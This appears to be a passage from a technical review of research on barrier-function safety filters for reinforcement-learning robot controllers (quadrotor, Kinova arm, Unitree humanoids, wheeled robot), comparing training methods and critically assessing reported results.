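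These results count against the view that filters generally destabilise training. The convergence problems that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention occurred in the unfiltered runs. Without a filter, ordinary PPO failed to converge when the violation penalty was above 1 or when episodes ended at the first violation.

### Flying the quadrotor

For the real flights, the policy commanded the drone's roll and pitch while it flew a figure eight twice in 15 seconds. The drone made five flights with each of five controllers, always with the filter on. The maximum return was 375:

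| Training | Return in flight | Input rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Full method, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| Full method, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Full method, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

The best filter-trained policy had a return 20% higher than the ordinary policy without a penalty, a much larger gain than in the first simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the filter's model was less accurate for the real drone, which made the filter more cautious, so adding it changed the environment more. A policy that had never trained with the filter would then be less prepared for it.

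Compared with the ordinary policy trained with a violation penalty, the gain was only 1.4%, and the control inputs were 39% jerkier. Training with the filter did little by itself to reduce chattering. With a correction weight of 0.1, the inputs were as jerky as those of the policy trained without the filter, and they became smoother only as that weight increased.

Model error also weakened the filter's guarantee. The largest prediction error in the identification data was 0.127, but because the data contained a significant number of outliers, the team designed the filter for errors up to 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. The guarantee would not cover any larger error in flight.

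### Filtering an existing policy

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) add a barrier filter to policies only after training. They argue that strict constraints during training can restrict exploration and slow convergence. A policy that learned its constraints in training also needs retraining when they change, whereas an engineer can add a new constraint to a runtime filter immediately.

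Their filter calculates the motor torques that the policy's command would produce. It then searches for joint accelerations that satisfy the limits on joint position, speed and torque and avoid self-collision. One version keeps the torques as close as possible to the policy's, and another does the same for the accelerations.

The first test ran the filter on a Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints, using a published PPO policy trained without safety constraints. When the arm moved between two targets 20 centimetres apart, the filter made no statistically significant difference to its path, and any deviation it added was within a margin of half a millimetre. This shows that the filter leaves safe behaviour alone, but it doesn't show how well the arm works when the filter has to intervene. In another test, with a changed starting configuration, the unfiltered policy moved the arm past a joint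 limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while the filtered arm stayed within its limits.

The Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, was harder to filter. Its walking policy had already learned about some constraints, because its training episodes could end at random when it broke a limit. The table gives violations per second on the real robot:

| Limit | No filter | Filter that matches torques | Filter that matches accelerations |
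|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the better filter, but nearly all of that drop was in torque violations, which an engineer could also prevent by capping each motor's torque. Limiting joint speed does need a barrier condition, and joint-speed violations fell by about a quarter with one filter and rose by about a quarter with the other. Each mode ran for only about a minute, so these differences could be due to chance.

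In simulation, both filters eliminated violations. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation and the physical robot to model error. The manufacturer's model had the robot's mass wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of its weight, and they could correct it only approximately. They predict from their analysis that when the model error is bounded, the robot can leave the safe set only by a bounded amount, which is consistent with the remaining speed violations.

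The team measured the effect on walking only in simulation, because falls could damage the robot. In 200 trials with aggressive speed commands, the median time before a trial ended was 2.59 seconds without the filter and about 3 seconds with it. Unfiltered trials ended as soon as the robot broke a joint or collision limit. When the team ignored those violations, the unfiltered robot lasted about as long as the filtered one, so the filter prevented violations without noticeably changing when the robot fell.

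On uneven ground, each controller lasted a median of 10 to 11 seconds. The constraints sometimes conflicted, leaving the filter without a solution. This happened in about 5% of cases when the filter matched torques and 11% when it matched accelerations. The controller then either damped the joints or returned to the policy's command with capped torques, and the safety guarantee no longer applied.

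These tests are evidence that adding a barrier filter only at deployment can cause little loss in performance. But walking doesn't usually require a robot to exceed its joint limits, so there was little reason for the policy and the filter to conflict.

### When the task pushes against the filter

The results were much worse when the task itself led into the forbidden region. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that make a humanoid copy a reference motion, such as one from a human operator. In one test, a Unitree G1 had to reach forward while a barrier filter kept its hand away from a ball in its path.

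The filter held the hand back, increasing its distance from the target. The policy responded by reaching forward again, and the robot began to oscillate violently. Corrections could also upset the robot's balance. In a simulated example, the robot bent sharply forward and raised a knee after a correction to its torso, and its hand then met another constraint while the robot was still recovering.

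The policy also had no information about the ball. Until the filter intervened, the policy received the same observations whether the ball was slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the hand's path, so it couldn't learn which way to move around the ball. A correction penalty alone can't solve this problem, because the policy would have to avoid corrections without any information that predicts where they will occur.

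Mohnot and colleagues' remedy, CoFiT, continues training an existing policy with the filter on. The policy receives the value of the nearest barrier, its rate of change, the direction in which the constraint pushes the action, and a short history of the filter's corrections. The reward penalizes both the corrections and proposed actions that violate the barrier condition.

A further penalty applies when the filter relaxes a constraint it can't satisfy. A worse proposed action may then increase the violation without increasing the correction, so a correction penalty wouldn't reflect the difference.

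On the real G1, an operator had to stop five of ten trials with a baseline policy that had also received further training. CoFiT completed all ten and spent 83% less total time in violation. If both policies had the same chance of needing a stop, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

In simulation, CoFiT also reduced violation time compared with policies that had only trained with the filter on, by 91% for one pretrained policy, TWIST2, and by 21% for another, SONIC. For TWIST2 at least, training with the filter on was therefore not enough to produce good behaviour. This doesn't contradict the theorem about the best filtered policy, because the theorem assumes that the policy observes the full state, which a policy that can't observe the ball doesn't do.

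### Removing the filter before deployment

In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wheeled robot could learn from a barrier filter and then drive without it. They trained SAC in simulation on a simple vehicle that moved forward at a fixed speed while the policy chose its steering rate. The vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting one obstacle. It earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for hitting the obstacle. A collision didn't end the episode, so a vehicle that stayed inside the obstacle could keep losing points.

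They compared ordinary SAC with three methods, using ten random seeds for each:

| Training | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | Near zero | Negative |
| Filter throughout training | High | Lower, with collisions |
| Penalty for disagreeing with the filter | Near zero | Negative |
| Filter that gradually fades out | Near the maximum | Near the maximum |

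Ordinary SAC never learned to reach the goal. Adding the filter after training didn't help, because it can prevent collisions but can't teach the policy how to get there. With the filter on throughout training, the learner reached its best return after about a million steps. But its critic gave high values to positions inside the obstacle, and the robot drove straight through the obstacle when the filter was off.

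The fading filter executed a weighted average of its own action and the policy's, and the weight on the filter's action fell to zero over five million steps. The learner first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle. By the end, it almost never came close enough to the obstacle to activate the filter. Changing the weight makes the environment non-stationary, which in theory can make data recorded earlier in training misleading, but SAC still learned the task. Because the vehicle loses the filter's protection during training, using this method to train a real robot would be risky.

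The failure of the penalty method is harder to interpret because the published formula adds the disagreement to the reward instead of subtracting it. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the learner received more reward for disagreeing with the filter, and its failure would be expected.

Guerrier and colleagues copied one trained policy per method to a four-wheeled robot and recorded ten drives without the filter. The paths closely matched those in simulation. The policy trained with a permanent filter reached the goal but drove through the obstacle region, while the policy trained with a fading filter usually turned away from the region and could recover after entering it. Filter dependence therefore carried over from the simulator to the real robot, but with only one policy per method, the test did not measure how much this dependence varies between training runs.

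Yang and colleagues also removed the filter before deploying on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained the robot in simulation with both a filter and a barrier reward, the combination that had nearly eliminated filter dependence in their navigation task. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier was the distance to the nearest obstacle. For stairs, it was the forward distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, to keep the robot from catching its toe.

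The real robot slowed down and steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them. It used a camera to locate the obstacles but not the stairs, which it climbed using only measurements of its own joints and motion. It climbed wooden steps 0.14 metres high and outdoor concrete stairs of different sizes. It also went up and down steps 0.3 metres high, where a robot running a policy without the barrier training caught its feet on a riser and stumbled.

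The evidence for these results is photographs and plots of individual runs. Yang and colleagues report no number of trials or success rate for the humanoid, so a reader can't tell how often either policy would fall. Their stair reward also included a target foot height that depended on the next step and a penalty for force on the swinging foot. It isn't clear whether the comparison policy had these terms. If it didn't, they could explain much of the difference, because lifting the foot higher prevents tripping. The humanoid tests also didn't include a policy with only the filter or only the barrier reward.

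*HULK* uses the same approach to help a G1 keep its balance while carrying heavy loads. In simulation, adding the barrier improved a combined measure of balance by 35.7%. But the policy on the real robot learned by imitating two other policies, and only one of them had trained with the barrier. The hardware results therefore don't isolate the barrier's effect.
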